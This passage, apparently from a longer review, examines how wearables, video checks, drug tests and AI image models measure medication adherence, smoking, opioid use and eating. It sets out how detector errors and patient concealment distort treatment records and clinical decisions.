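Joining windows into events helps less with medication than with meals. Morshed's meal detector could wait for 20 eating gestures, but the natural medication gestures in Odhiambo's study averaged about 18 seconds, or roughly two ten-second windows. If errors were independent, requiring two flagged windows in a row would cut false events to about one every two days (5,759 pairs × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.6 a day). But they are unlikely to be independent, since a person sipping coffee will probably repeat the same confusing movement a few seconds later. If half of the 58 false windows were followed by another, 29 false events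 a day would remain.

A designer might instead search only the hour when a dose is due. That hour contains 360 windows, so a detector with 99% specificity would still produce three or four false detections on average. The chance of at least one, again assuming independent errors, is

$$1 - 0.99^{360} \approx 0.97$$

A programme that counted any detection during that hour as a dose would record nearly perfect adherence for a patient who forgot every pill. The patient wouldn't have deceived anyone, and neither patient nor doctor would have an obvious reason to doubt the record.

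### Watching the patient swallow

Tuberculosis programmes have long asked patients to take their medicine in front of a health worker. Seeing a patient take a dose is stronger evidence than an opened box or a hand gesture, but patients under observation still miss doses. In the randomised trial reported in *Effectiveness of a digital medication event reminder and monitor device*, 19.3% of the patients assigned to direct observation had at least one negative urine test, compared with 3.5% of those who used a reminder and monitoring device at home.

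Patients who film themselves taking their medication don't have to travel to be observed. In the Nanshan district of Shenzhen, China, tuberculosis patients film themselves showing their pills, putting them in the mouth and swallowing them. Community health workers reviewed these videos, and patients who uploaded enough of them earned about 90 yuan ($13) a month. In *An Artificial Intelligence Supervision Program to Improve Video-Observed Therapy*, Guo, Bai and colleagues (2026) worried that the payments would encourage people to upload deceptive videos.

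Tuberculosis specialists reviewed 7,237 of the videos and found that 1,584 were missing at least one of the three actions. The health workers had approved all 1,584. They had too many other duties to watch carefully, but they also received payment for high adherence among their patients, which Guo and colleagues say may have influenced their judgement.

Guo and colleagues built software to check such videos. One part identifies the pills by their appearance, and another tracks the image and the position of the body to determine whether the patient put the medicine in the mouth and swallowed it. On the same videos, the software flagged 72.7% of the 1,584 incomplete ones and wrongly flagged 11.9% of the complete ones. It approved the other 433 incomplete videos. In 285 of those, the only missing action was showing the pills to the camera, so the software approved them without clear evidence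 of what the patient swallowed.

A patient may submit an incomplete video without meaning to deceive, for example by forgetting to hold up the pills. Even a complete video doesn't prove that the patient took the full dose. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their software can't detect a patient who spits out the medicine after appearing to swallow it, or who swallows less than the full dose shown. They checked the software's decisions against specialists' viewing of the videos, not a drug test, so approving such a patient's video would count as correct.

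The follow-up also relies on patients' own reports, because when the software flags a video, a health worker phones the patient and records the answer as the final result. Similar calls lowered the specificity of 99DOTS. In a before-and-after comparison of 307 patients, the software did not improve adherence or treatment success, though the programme had stopped paying for uploads by then, which may have hidden a benefit. Reports of side effects rose from 35.6% of patients to 67.7%, probably because health workers were phoning more of them.

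The Shenzhen app records and uploads video in real time and does not accept stored videos, which blocks the simplest kind of replay, resubmitting an old video. Guo and colleagues sorted the videos by the actions they showed, so they report no detection rate for recordings played in front of the camera or for computer-generated videos. The server deletes each approved video immediately, which protects the patient's privacy but prevents anyone from examining a suspicious approval later.

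Other video systems have been tested on a smaller scale. A Ugandan system in Zary's review found 95% of the doses that researchers could see in the videos but had a specificity of only 55%. *Rational Drug Use Support System* used 357 short videos from 31 people and split them at random by recording, so the same person could appear in both the training and the test set, which makes recognition easier. Guo and colleagues avoided this by keeping each person's videos in one set.

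### Comparing video with drug levels

AiCure, a commercial phone app, uses the camera to identify the patient and the pill and to confirm that the patient swallows it. Two trials of the app measured drugs in the blood, which the Shenzhen study did not do.

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Reduce the Risk of Nonadherence* (2017) describes a 12-week randomised trial with 28 stroke patients taking drugs that prevent blood clots. Blood tests indicated adherence in all 15 tested patients who used a monitoring app and in six of the 12 tested patients without daily monitoring. This is encouraging evidence that monitoring can change behaviour, though the trial was very small. The trial can't show how well the app detects deception, because the blood tests found no non-adherent patients in the app group.

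The schizophrenia trial is more informative on that point. Bain and colleagues, who included AiCure staff, studied 75 participants in a trial of an experimental drug. Fifty-three chose the app and 22 chose to have someone watch them take the drug at least three times a week. Among participants given the active drug, an average of 89.7% of blood samples from the app group contained measurable levels of it, compared with 71.9% from the observed group. The difference could be due to chance (P = 0.08), and people who chose the app may have differed from the others to begin with.

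The app's adherence figures correlated only weakly with the blood tests (correlation 0.33, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.65), and the data are compatible with no relationship. Bain and colleagues point out that the app could record up to 540 capsules per person while the blood tests gave at most nine samples, and that some people had given blood before they started using the app. The drug also stays in the blood long enough that a sample may look normal after a missed dose.

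Reviewers flagged 19 of the 53 app users for suspicious behaviour on video, such as leaning out of view, turning the phone away or spitting out the drug. Among those on the active drug with blood results, the average share of samples containing it was 78.9% for flagged users and 95.7% for the rest. The videos therefore gave useful warnings of missed doses, although most samples from flagged users still contained the drug. *Artificial intelligence-based tools for patient support to enhance medication adherence* describes a later version of the process, which separates strong evidence of a missed dose ("red alerts") from suspicious behaviour ("orange alerts") and has people review the flagged videos.

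### Sensors in pills and drugs in the body

Patients swallow an ingestible sensor with their medicine, and a device worn on the body then detects the sensor. In two American studies reviewed by Zary and colleagues, this method detected at least 95% of the doses that staff had watched patients take. The reviewers could not calculate specificity because the studies included no untaken doses. The signal is good evidence that somebody swallowed the sensor, but it doesn't show whether the body absorbed the drug. The record would presumably look the same if the patient had given both the pill and the wearable device to someone else.

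Measuring drug levels comes closest to proving that a patient took a medication, but each test covers a limited period. The urine test in India turns purple or blue if the person took isoniazid within about a day, turns green if they took it one to two days ago, and stays yellow if they took it earlier. A patient who took a pill every second day could therefore pass every test while missing half the doses. Patients could also pass by taking a pill just before a test they knew was coming, so the researchers arrived unannounced.

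The test also gives some wrong results. Subbaraman and colleagues put its sensitivity above 99% for a dose taken in the past day. Its specificity is 88% for people who have taken nothing for three days, so about one in eight of them would still pass. The blood tests in the schizophrenia trial could also miss skipped doses, because any measurable amount of the drug counted as adherence for that week.

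### Forgetting, device failure and deception

Comparing a device's record with a drug test can help show why the record is wrong. In the 99DOTS study, 157 people had the drug in their urine but had not called. They were taking their medicine, and the record was wrong because the phone system had failed or they hadn't used it. Another 44 people had not called and had no drug in their urine. They had missed doses, by accident or on purpose, but had not hidden it. The remaining 28 had called but had no drug in their urine. Deception is the most likely explanation for this group, though a few might have called and then forgotten the pill.

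By this count, unreported doses were more than five times as common as false reports, but false reports still hid 28 of the 72 people the programme most needed to find.

Call records and urine tests don't show why somebody missed a dose. Video can give some indication, because a person who shows a pill to the camera and then spits it out is unlikely to have done so by accident. The schizophrenia trial is therefore the only one of these studies with both direct evidence of apparent deception and measurements of drug levels. But six of its 19 flagged participants were taking a placebo, so a blood test could not show whether they had swallowed their pills.

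The other studies can't separate the causes. The ingestible-sensor studies included no untaken doses, and Odhiambo and colleagues had no drug test or video of the swallow. In the Shenzhen study, the specialists' categories group patients who forgot to show the pills with patients who meant to hide something.

### When a false record changes the prescription

When a treatment isn't working, a doctor has to decide whether the drug has failed or the patient hasn't taken it. A false record of good adherence suggests that the drug has failed. None of these studies followed what doctors did next, so the harm described here is inferred from how prescribing works.

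Suppose a patient with high blood pressure takes a 10 mg tablet every second day, an average of 5 mg a day, but the record shows one every day. The patient's blood pressure stays high, so the doctor doubles the dose to 20 mg. If the patient keeps skipping every second day, the average rises to 10 mg a day without dramatic effect. But if the patient goes into hospital, where nurses give every dose, the daily amount becomes 20 mg, four times what the body was used to, and the patient could faint or fall. With a drug that prevents blood clots, the same jump could cause bleeding.

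Changing the drug can also do harm. A doctor who sees that tuberculosis bacteria have survived months of apparently perfect treatment may suspect drug resistance and prescribe medicines with worse side effects. A patient who was skipping the first drug may well skip the second, and the doctor will have given up on a treatment that might have worked.

False records also matter more in these decisions than their overall frequency suggests. Suppose 1,000 patients have records showing good adherence, but 70 of them are not taking the drug, about the same proportion as among those who called 99DOTS. Suppose too that 80% of people who take the drug improve, compared with 10% of those who don't. Of the 930 who take it, 186 fail to improve, and so do 63 of the other 70. Although only 7% of the records are false, about 25% of the patients who seem to need a stronger treatment have not taken the one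 they were given.

The mistake can spread to later research that uses the patients' records. *Revealing Treatment Non-Adherence Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Using Large Language Models* (2025) used a language model to search doctors' notes for patients who had not followed their treatment, with instructions to flag only problems that the notes stated explicitly. A patient who had misled the doctor about taking a drug would not be flagged, and an analyst could mistake the effect of the missed doses for evidence that the drug doesn't work.

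When records miss doses that a patient took, a doctor may make the opposite error, blaming missed doses when the drug has failed and delaying a necessary change in treatment. In Shenzhen, patients who upload no video for more than three days usually have to start taking their medicine under direct observation, even if they swallowed every pill.

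## Smoking and opioid use

Unlike medication monitoring, which should record an event every day, monitoring for smoking or drug use should ideally record none, so a broken detector can make a patient look successful. In the mindfulness trial by Vinci and colleagues, the software missed nearly all smoking because of a mismatched orientation setting in the wrist sensors. Only five completed questionnaires followed a detected cigarette. The 38 participants smoked about 15 cigarettes a day and were asked to wear the sensors for four days before their quit date. At that rate, they would have smoked more than 2,000 in those four days alone. The app did not send a questionnaire after every cigarette, but five is still far too few.

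The fault was easier to recognise because participants were still smoking in those first days. After the quit date, the same empty record would have looked like abstinence.

### From a hand movement to a cigarette

The detector in that trial, puffMarker, combines movement sensors on both wrists with a band that measures how the chest expands. According to *Sense2Stop* (Battalio, Conroy and colleagues, 2021), the software first picks out movements that bring a hand to the mouth. It discards those whose duration, hand position or amount of movement suggests eating or yawning. For each remaining movement, it finds the matching breath and measures both the breath and finer wrist motions. A trained model then classifies the combination as a puff or not.

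The software records smoking only when it detects at least four puffs close together. It ignores the wearer's non-dominant hand because earlier research found that few people smoke with it.

The breathing signal probably makes it harder to fake a cigarette, since raising an empty hand to the mouth doesn't produce a smoker's breathing pattern. But it could also make a real cigarette easier to miss. If the software needs both signals to recognise a puff, losing either one hides it, and a loose chest band would do this by accident.

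The four-puff rule reduces false alarms but makes short lapses easier to miss. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of detecting each puff, independently of the others. It would detect at least four of the 12 puffs in a full cigarette about 93% of the time, but at least four of the five puffs from a shared cigarette only 19% of the time. The rule could never count a lapse of two or three puffs. Short lapses matter in treatment because about 95% of smokers who slip during a quit attempt, perhaps by taking only a few puffs, eventually return to their old level of smoking, according to *Laboratory Validation of Inertial Body Sensors to Detect Cigarette Smoking Arm Movements*.

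### Tests on people who were quitting

In *puffMarker*, Saleheen, Ali and colleagues (2015) trained a puff-detection model on 40 hours of recordings from six daily smokers. In cross-validation, it found 96.9% of puffs, with a false-positive rate of 1.1%. They then applied it to recordings from people who had just tried to quit. Among 32 people who lapsed within three days, it correctly identified the time of the first lapse for 28 (87.5%).

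Battalio and colleagues cite that percentage as the model's recall in the field, but it covers only each person's first lapse, so it doesn't measure the share of all cigarettes the model would find. Measuring the first lapse makes sense because people most need help then, but an insurer or a trial counting cigarettes would need a different figure.

Saleheen and colleagues also tested the model on 84 smoke-free days from 28 people who did not lapse, and it detected one false smoking episode every six days on average. This is a low rate for a device that monitors every hand movement, but the errors add up. Over ten days, an honest non-smoker could expect about 1.7 false episodes. If they occur at random, the chance of at least one is

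$$1 - e^{-10/6} \approx 0.81$$

A programme that treated any detected episode as a relapse would wrongly accuse about four in five successful quitters within ten days.

To judge a detector, researchers also need to know when people smoked, and smokers often can't or won't say. *Using Intensive Longitudinal Data Collected via Mobile Phone to Detect Imminent Lapse* had to exclude 54 of 146 participants because the researchers couldn't determine when they had first lapsed, or because their accounts conflicted with each other or with a breath test. Those exclusions leave a cleaner sample but may remove the people whose smoking is hardest to track. None of the studies included in a 2023 review, *Within‐person associations between psychological and contextual factors and lapse incidence in smokers*, had used sensors to detect lapses passively.

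### Newer detectors

Many newer systems do without the chest band, which few people would wear for long. In *Presenting and Evaluating a Smartwatch-Based Intervention for Smoking Relapse (StopWatch)*, 18 smokers tried a watch that recognised smoking from hand movements and displayed a supportive message. They generally found the messages relevant, but the battery caused problems. A flat battery or a wrong sensor setting can leave a record that shows no cigarettes even if the wearer smoked.

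Other researchers have kept the breathing sensor or added another source of evidence. *Harnessing machine learning in contemporary tobacco research*, a review, describes DeepPuff, a neural network that detects smoke inhalations from breathing and hand gestures about as well as people labelling video. *Cigarette Smoking Detection with an Inertial Sensor and a Smart Lighter* pairs a wrist sensor with an instrumented lighter. Unlike wrist movements, the lighter can show that something was lit, but only if the smoker uses it.

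Smith, Azeem and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Concurrent Identification of Human Activities with a Single Unifying Neural Network*, trained one model to recognise smoking, eating, exercise and taking medicine from a watch's accelerometer. Sixty adults performed the activities in a laboratory. They could eat real pizza, but they mimed taking pills from empty bottles and used a drinking straw as a cigarette. The model detected 82% of the smoking by people outside its training data, the lowest share for any of its five labels.

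All participants wore the watch on the right wrist, which may have made the gestures less natural for the 13% who were left-handed. They also performed the activities in the same order, with smoking last. The model analyzed about 130 seconds of movement at a time, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that it may have learned the order as well as the gestures. It could not rely on that order in daily life, where people may smoke before or after any activity.

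A more ambitious approach is to predict smoking before it happens. *Smartphone movement data can reliably predict smoking lapses and cravings* (2026) reports 85% accuracy in predicting smoking within the next five minutes from a phone's motion sensors. If both sensitivity and specificity were 85%, a smaller share of the warnings would be correct as treatment worked and the person smoked less. Sixteen waking hours contain 192 five-minute windows. For someone smoking 15 cigarettes a day, the phone would give about 13 correct warnings and 27 false ones. For someone who had nearly quit and lapsed once that day, it would give at most one correct warning and about 29 false ones.

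### When a wrong detection changes the support

*Sense2Stop* was designed to test whether support works best when a smoker is stressed. The protocol called for 75 people to wear the sensors for four days before quitting and ten days afterwards. The software would continually check whether the person was stressed and randomly either open a stress-management app or send no prompt. Battalio and colleagues would compare stress and smoking over the next two hours with and without a prompt. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's registry entry for *Sense2Stop* lists the trial as completed, but the researchers do not appear to have published its main results.

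In this trial, a detection error could change later support as well as the current message. Participants who had not lapsed were to receive an average of three prompts a day, half of them during stress. After a lapse, the average fell to 2.5, with one during stress, because earlier research had found fewer episodes of stress once people resumed smoking. If a lapse was wrongly recorded on the quit date, someone who had quit would receive about five fewer prompts during stress over the ten days. Someone whose lapse went undetected would stay on the schedule for people who hadn't smoked.

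Errors in detecting stress would also affect the timing. According to *Dynamic models of stress-smoking responses based on high-frequency sensor data*, the same stress detector's median accuracy against people's own reports was 90% in the laboratory but 72% in daily life. The detector can't assess stress during physical activity because exercise causes similar changes in the heart and breathing.

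False detections can have longer effects when software learns from them. Horvath, Pittman and colleagues (2024), in *Smartband-based smoking detection and real-time brief mindfulness intervention*, gave a wristband to people who wanted to smoke less and analysed the 115 who wore it for at least a day. For the first 21 days, the band recorded when they smoked. From day 28, they received an exercise for coping with cravings within 15 minutes of any time when the record showed more than one smoking event on any earlier day. A few false events in the first three weeks could therefore trigger unneeded messages at the same time of day for the next month.

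The participants received about 17 of these messages a day. Horvath and colleagues regard this as support for their method because participants smoked about 19 cigarettes a day at the start. But the software waited at least 45 minutes between messages, and 17 messages at that spacing fill about twelve and a half hours, so it may have classified most of the waking day as risky. Participants reported at least moderate craving for only 64% of the messages they opened and completed 8% of those sent. Most said the messages came too often.

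Participants also received an exercise whenever the band detected a cigarette, but many cigarettes probably didn't trigger one. They received an average of 2.7 of these exercises a day, while those who completed the final survey still reported smoking an average of 9.4 cigarettes a day. If those averages are comparable, more than two-thirds of cigarettes triggered no exercise. The band may have failed to detect them, but people also wore it on only 70% of days, and about half had trouble keeping it connected to their phones.

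This shortfall is hard to see in the trial's headline accuracy of 90%, which is the share of answered alerts that wearers confirmed and excludes cigarettes the band missed. The figure also depends on honest answers, since a smoker who denied a real cigarette would make a correct alert look false.

Programmes can avoid sensor errors by asking people directly, but they then depend entirely on what people choose to report. Smart-T, an app described by the University of Oklahoma Health Sciences Center, asked smokers up to five times a day about their urges, mood, stress and who they were with, then calculated their risk from the answers.

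### What breath and saliva tests add

Burning tobacco produces carbon monoxide, which a smoker breathes out for some hours after smoking. The body breaks down nicotine into cotinine, which stays in saliva, urine and blood for days. Neither a carbon monoxide test nor a cotinine test records the time of an individual cigarette, and the results of both differ from a wrist sensor's when a person switches to vaping or nicotine patches.

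| | Wrist movement | Carbon monoxide in breath | Cotinine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | The moment of smoking, if the person is wearing the device | Mainly the past day | Several days |
| Vaping nicotine | May look like smoking | Usually no rise | Positive |
| Nicotine patches | Not detected | No rise | Positive |
| Main gap | What was in the hand | Smoking well before the test | Where the nicotine came from |

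Vinci and colleagues gave participants six weeks of nicotine replacement and allowed them to use e-cigarettes, so a cotinine test could not have distinguished people who had quit from people who still smoked. They tested breath carbon monoxide instead, with a cutoff of 6 parts per million. At the end of treatment, 13 of the 38 participants had a confirmed smoke-free week. But a breath test provides little evidence about the earlier days of that week, for which the study still relied on the participants' word.

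By contrast, *Sense2Stop* excluded people using nicotine replacement or other tobacco products. This exclusion would make a cotinine test easier to interpret but leave out many ordinary quitters. A puff detector might well mistake vaping for smoking, because both involve a hand movement and a deep breath. These studies did not measure how often that happens. In a programme that recommends e-cigarettes as a substitute, a detector that made this mistake would record a patient's success as a relapse.

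A wearable and a biological test can disagree without either being faulty. If the band records a cigarette on Monday and a breath test is negative on Thursday, the person may have smoked only on Monday. If a cotinine test is positive and the band recorded nothing, the person may have used a nicotine patch, smoked without wearing the band, or smoked a cigarette the band missed. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what treatment the person was using and when they wore the band.

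### Opioid doses in hospital and at home

People swallow, smoke, snort or inject opioids, so wearables track the drug's effects on the body instead of a standard hand movement. Opioids slow breathing and tend to make people still and drowsy. They can also change the heart rate and warm the skin by widening its blood vessels. Some wristbands also measure the skin's electrical conductivity, which rises with sweating.

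In *Wearable Biosensors to Detect Physiologic Change During Opioid Use* (2016), Carreiro, Wittbold and colleagues put a wristband on 30 emergency patients who received an intravenous opioid for pain. Afterwards, the patients moved less and their skin became warmer, but skin conductance did not change consistently. Fidgeting fell more among heavy opioid users than among the others, which suggests that a model trained on one group may work differently on the other.

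OpiTrack, which Gullapalli, Carreiro and colleagues described in 2021, used such signals to detect individual opioid doses. The researchers recorded 36 patients admitted to hospital with acute pain, following each for one to 14 days. The recordings included 339 doses, and hospital records showed when staff had given them. The best model had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.77 for detecting time windows that contained a dose.

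A model with these error rates would be hard to use for detecting relapse because relapse is rare. If a person in recovery used an opioid in ten of 1,000 windows, the model would correctly flag eight windows and wrongly flag about 228.

The hospital setting also makes it hard to know what the model learned. A patient whose pain eases may relax, move less and fall asleep, and another painkiller could presumably have some of the same effects. Someone who relapses at home may not be in pain, may take an unknown amount of fentanyl, and may also drink alcohol or take sedatives. OpiTrack provides evidence that a wristband can detect many supervised doses, but it didn't test illicit use in daily life.

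Three years later, *Pharmacokinetics-Informed Neural Network for Predicting Opioid Administration Moments with Wearable Sensors* extended the work beyond the hospital. Gullapalli and colleagues followed 42 people who had prescriptions for opioids, and their model accounted for the expected rise and fall of the drug in the blood. The recordings contained 187 doses in the hospital but only 40 after discharge. At home, the researchers relied on patients to report their doses, but a relapse detector would be most useful for the people most likely to conceal them. If a patient concealed an extra dose and the model detected it, the researchers would have counted a false alarm.

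### Relapse, treatment and overdose

The harm from missing opioid use depends on what the device is for. If a device meant to detect relapse misses one, a counsellor doesn't call or a supportive message isn't sent. The patient may still get help at the next appointment, although with fentanyl a single relapse can be fatal.

A treatment programme checking that patients take their prescribed medicine wants to detect an opioid, because methadone and buprenorphine, the main medicines for opioid addiction, are opioids themselves. If a detector misses a dose, a patient who took it may appear to have skipped or sold it, and could lose permission to take medicine home. Long-term patients are tolerant and take their medicine regularly, so each dose probably affects their heart rate and movement less than a hospital injection affects a new user's. A wristband might also be unable to distinguish the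 prescribed opioid from others.

An undetected overdose can kill within minutes, and a device that monitors for overdoses has to detect dangerously slow breathing, whatever the cause. In *Opioid overdose detection using smartphones*, Nandakumar, Gollakota and Sunshine (2019) used a phone as short-range sonar to measure chest movements. They tested it on 94 people at a supervised injection site in Vancouver, where it detected pauses in breathing with 96% sensitivity and very slow breathing with 87%. It also detected 19 of 20 overdoses simulated under anaesthesia.

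Staff at the site could intervene when somebody stopped breathing, even if the phone missed it. The 13% of slow-breathing cases that the phone missed would matter far more for someone using opioids alone at home. Even a correct alarm can save a life only if someone nearby has naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, or the device can give it. False alarms are less harmful here, but frequent ones could lead a user to switch the system off.

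An accurate relapse detector could still be too slow to warn of an overdose. OpiTrack looks for patterns over a window of time, so its result may arrive after the dose has taken full effect. A counsellor could use that result, but it may come too late for an ambulance to help.

### Rewarding a test taken at home

Contingency management usually relies on a biological check, so the patient has to travel to a clinic several times a week. Remote programmes replace the visit with a video in which the patient shows their face, provides the sample and displays the result. Staff check that the person matches the account before releasing the reward. *Effects of an Internet-based voucher reinforcement program for smoking abstinence* (Dallery and Glenn, 2005) describes an early example, in which four heavy smokers filmed carbon monoxide breath tests twice a day. Frequent tests suit carbon monoxide because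 it disappears quickly.

The wristband trial by Horvath and colleagues shows how few reported successes may be verified, although it didn't pay people for negative tests. Fourteen participants reported a smoke-free week, and the researchers posted each of them a saliva test to take on video. Five completed it. Two tests confirmed abstinence, two were positive for cotinine and one was invalid. Shipping delays during the pandemic explain part of the poor response.

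The two positive results do not show that anyone lied, because products containing nicotine also produce cotinine. Across the trial, 21 people said they had used another method of quitting, such as medication, nicotine replacement or e-cigarettes. The nine missing results are just as hard to interpret. Many reward programmes treat a missing sample as positive, which removes the incentive to skip a test after using but also penalises patients whose parcel is late or whose phone breaks.

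Basic opiate tests detect morphine and related drugs but can miss fentanyl, methadone and buprenorphine, each of which needs its own test. Fentanyl can also take a long time to clear from the body. *Protracted renal clearance of fentanyl in persons with opioid use disorder* (Huhn, Hobelmann and colleagues, 2020) reports urine tests from 12 people after they had stopped using. Fentanyl remained detectable for an average of about a week, and its main breakdown product for nearly two. A programme that expected a negative test within three days would deny rewards to many people who had stopped.

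To confirm treatment, staff look for a positive test for the prescribed drug. Methadone clinics often watch the patient swallow the dose, and some programmes let patients film themselves taking buprenorphine. Buprenorphine tablets dissolve under the tongue over several minutes, so a short video of the patient putting one in their mouth is weaker evidence than it would be for a swallowed pill. Laboratories can also test urine for the substances the body produces when it breaks down buprenorphine, which gives better evidence that the patient absorbed the drug.

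None of these studies measured how often patients submitted someone else's sample or tampered with their own. A low number of rejected videos would not show that such deception is rare, because reviewers can reject only what they notice. Programmes can schedule some tests at random times, which makes a sample prepared in advance less useful.

### How someone might deceive these detectors

It appears that no researchers have published an experiment in which they attacked a smoking or opioid detector with computed changes to its signals, or paid people to fool one. The risk of deliberate deception must therefore be inferred from the mistakes these systems already make and from tests in which people imitated the event being detected.

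Smith and colleagues unintentionally came close to such a test. Their participants pretended to smoke a straw, and the model labelled most of those movements as smoking. This shows that the movement can be recognisable without any smoke, but it doesn't prove that a detector trained on real cigarettes would be fooled, because they also trained the model on people using straws. A detector that also measures breathing would probably be harder to fool in this way.

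The evidence is more direct for overdose alarms. In *Closed-loop wearable naloxone injector system* (2021), Chan, Iyer and colleagues tested a device that injects naloxone when the wearer stops breathing. Healthy volunteers held their breath to imitate an overdose, and the device gave the injection. The researchers intended this result, since they could not give volunteers a real overdose, but it also means that the device responds to stopped breathing and not to the opioid.

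Patients could hide opioid use by taking the wristband off or handing it to someone else, the "collaborative non-adherence" that Singh and colleagues study. Faking use seems less attractive to patients, although an outsider might do it to discredit someone. Sleep, rest and a warm room could each produce part of the pattern associated with opioid use, and OpiTrack's specificity of 0.77 suggests that ordinary life would produce many false records of use even without deliberate faking.

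Smokers may not need to fool the detector if the programme lets them overrule it. In *Sense2Stop*, the researchers planned to discard any smoking episode that the sensors detected but the participant did not report, and to accept a reported cigarette even if the sensors had found nothing. Battalio and colleagues justify this partly by noting that smokers tend to under-report their smoking, which is a good reason to believe reports of smoking but also a reason to doubt denials. Under this rule, a participant could remove a correctly detected cigarette from the results by not reporting it.

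The researchers' caution was understandable, since nobody had validated puffMarker against biological tests outside the laboratory. They also planned a second analysis that would simulate 1,000 possible smoking histories from the sensor data and the reports, allowing for errors in both. This would keep some information from unconfirmed detections, but its results would depend on how often the researchers assumed participants hid that they had smoked.

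The payments in *Sense2Stop* created a small opposite incentive, to report cigarettes that participants hadn't smoked. Participants could earn up to 75 cents for each survey that followed a reported cigarette, for at most 42 surveys, or $31.50 in total. The researchers limited these surveys to three or four a day to avoid rewarding smoking. This also limits what someone could earn by inventing cigarettes, but each false report would still count as smoking in the results.

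## Dietary monitoring

A diet programme has to determine whether a person ate at a particular time, what the food was and how much of it they ate. Bahador, in *Deep Learning–Based Multimodal Data Fusion*, calls these problems food intake detection, food type classification and food content estimation. An app may combine the results into a single diary entry, such as "lunch, 620 kcal", even if each part came from a different sensor or from the user.

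| Method | Did the person eat? | What? | How much? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist motion | Yes, from repeated hand-to-mouth movements | No | A count of bites at best |
| Chewing or swallowing sensor | Yes, but chewing sensors miss most drinks | Hardly | A count of chews or swallows |
| Wearable camera | Only that food was in view | Yes | Roughly |
| Food photograph | Only that someone photographed food | Yes | An estimate |
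| Glucose monitor | Suggests that carbohydrate reached the blood | No | Carbohydrate only, and roughly |

*A Scoping Review of Sensor-Based Capture of Eating and Drinking Occasions* warns that chewing sensors may mistake chewing gum for a meal and miss soft foods such as yogurt. One pair of sensor glasses in the review gave wearers between 0 and 11 false alarms a day, and the test of the glasses did not count missed meals.

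### Detecting meals in daily life

In *Generalizable framework of eating episode detection on free-living wrist-worn wearable data*, Wang, De Schuyteneer and colleagues (2026) tested a wrist-worn eating detector on people whose data had not been used to train it. In the largest test, 349 people in the United States each wore a motion sensor on the dominant wrist for a day and pressed a button at the start and end of every meal or snack. The detector found 801 of the 1,107 episodes they marked, a sensitivity of 72.4%. It also made 225 false detections, or about two for every three people. A detection counted as correct if it overlapped a marked episode at all, so detecting only the last few minutes of a dinner was enough.

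This test depends on the wearers pressing the button, so if the detector found a meal that a wearer had concealed, it would count as a false alarm. The same problem applies to the opioid doses that patients reported at home.

The same detector found 146 of 171 scheduled meals and snacks among 57 women in treatment for eating disorders, and made 51 false detections. Some people with eating disorders have strong reasons to hide what they eat, or that they haven't eaten. But these patients ate at fixed times under observation, and the researchers checked the detections against the clinic's timetable, so the test doesn't show how well the detector works when patients hide their eating habits.

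Adding a camera increases the number of meals detected. *Integrated image and sensor-based food intake detection in free-living* (Ghosh, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which 30 people wore glasses with an accelerometer and a camera that took a picture every 15 seconds. On a day without restrictions, the combined system detected 94.59% of 111 meals, and 70.47% of its detections were real. That works out to 105 meals found and 44 false detections, or about 1.5 per person.

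Ghosh and colleagues present the combination as a way to reduce false detections, and it produced far fewer than the camera alone. Compared with the accelerometer alone, however, it found nine more meals but made 14 more false detections. The camera can't show whether the wearer ate the food in front of them, which might be on a friend's plate or still in the pan.

People made the reference for this test by reviewing pictures taken by the same glasses. A meal eaten with the glasses off would be missing from both the detector's output and the reference, so it would not lower the reported sensitivity. Therefore, neither this study nor the wrist study shows what share of deliberately hidden meals a detector would find.

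### Estimating a meal from a photograph

General-purpose AI models that accept images can now estimate the energy and nutrients in a meal. In *Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error*, Li (2026) tested eight current models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 802 meals from a feeding trial in Perth, Australia. Trial staff had weighed every item before and after the meal, so Li could compare the estimates with what people had eaten.

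When the models received the before and after photographs together, their average error ranged from 16.7% to 24.9% of the energy in an average meal. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best result. Its average error over a whole day was only −0.5%, but about 95% of its estimates for individual days should fall between 28% too low and 27% too high. If someone ate 2,000 kcal in a day, the recorded total could therefore be anywhere from about 1,440 to 2,540 kcal. The other seven models had wider ranges.

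An average can also look accurate because two errors cancel out. With only the photograph taken before the meal, Claude Sonnet 5.5 underestimated the food served by 104 kcal per meal, but it also counted food that people left on the tray, which averaged 103 kcal. Its average error was therefore 1 kcal, which would not hold for someone who always clears the plate.

The models also overestimated intake on days when people ate little and underestimated it on days when people ate a lot, with the error shifting by 11 to 22 percentage points for each doubling of intake. If a model were exactly right for a 1,500 kcal day, it would underestimate a 3,000 kcal day by about 330 to 660 kcal. In a programme that looks for binges or severe restriction, the models would therefore tend to make both appear less extreme than they were.

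The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its only author, Li, works for a health company. All the food came from one kitchen and was photographed on a tray beside a colour card. Photographs taken in a dim restaurant may well give worse results.

### Hiding or misstating food

The simplest way to hide a snack is to leave it out of the diary, which works on any system that relies on user entries. A wearable might still detect it, but short eating episodes are hard to detect. Ghosh and colleagues report that their glasses missed a bite of chips, a few bites of yogurt and a small chocolate. The wrist detector discards any episode shorter than three minutes, which reduces false alarms but removes many real snacks.

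Selective photography leaves out some of the food a person eats, or shows food they don't eat. Li measured the second problem in a trial where nobody was trying to falsify their record. Four of the models estimated the served food fairly accurately from the first photograph, but overestimated what people ate by 95 to 141 kcal per meal because people left some of it. A second photograph improved most models' estimates when they assessed both together. When a model assessed each photograph separately, it still reported hundreds of kilocalories for a nearly empty tray. These figures don't show how much someone could distort the record by choosing photographs deliberately.

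Unusual movements can also make a wrist detector fail. *A Systematic Review of Sensor-Based Methods for Measurement of Eating Behavior* reports that one wrist-worn bite counter was hard to use while eating naturally because it needed a similar wrist movement at every bite. The position of the device matters even more. When Wang, De Schuyteneer and colleagues assumed the wrong sensor orientation for everyone, their detector found as few as 30 of the 1,107 episodes. They largely solved this by having the software try four orientations for each person and keep the one in which it detected the most eating. These problems came from ordinary differences between wearers. To test deliberate disguise, researchers would have to pay people to eat undetected, much as Saeb and colleagues paid people to fool a phone.

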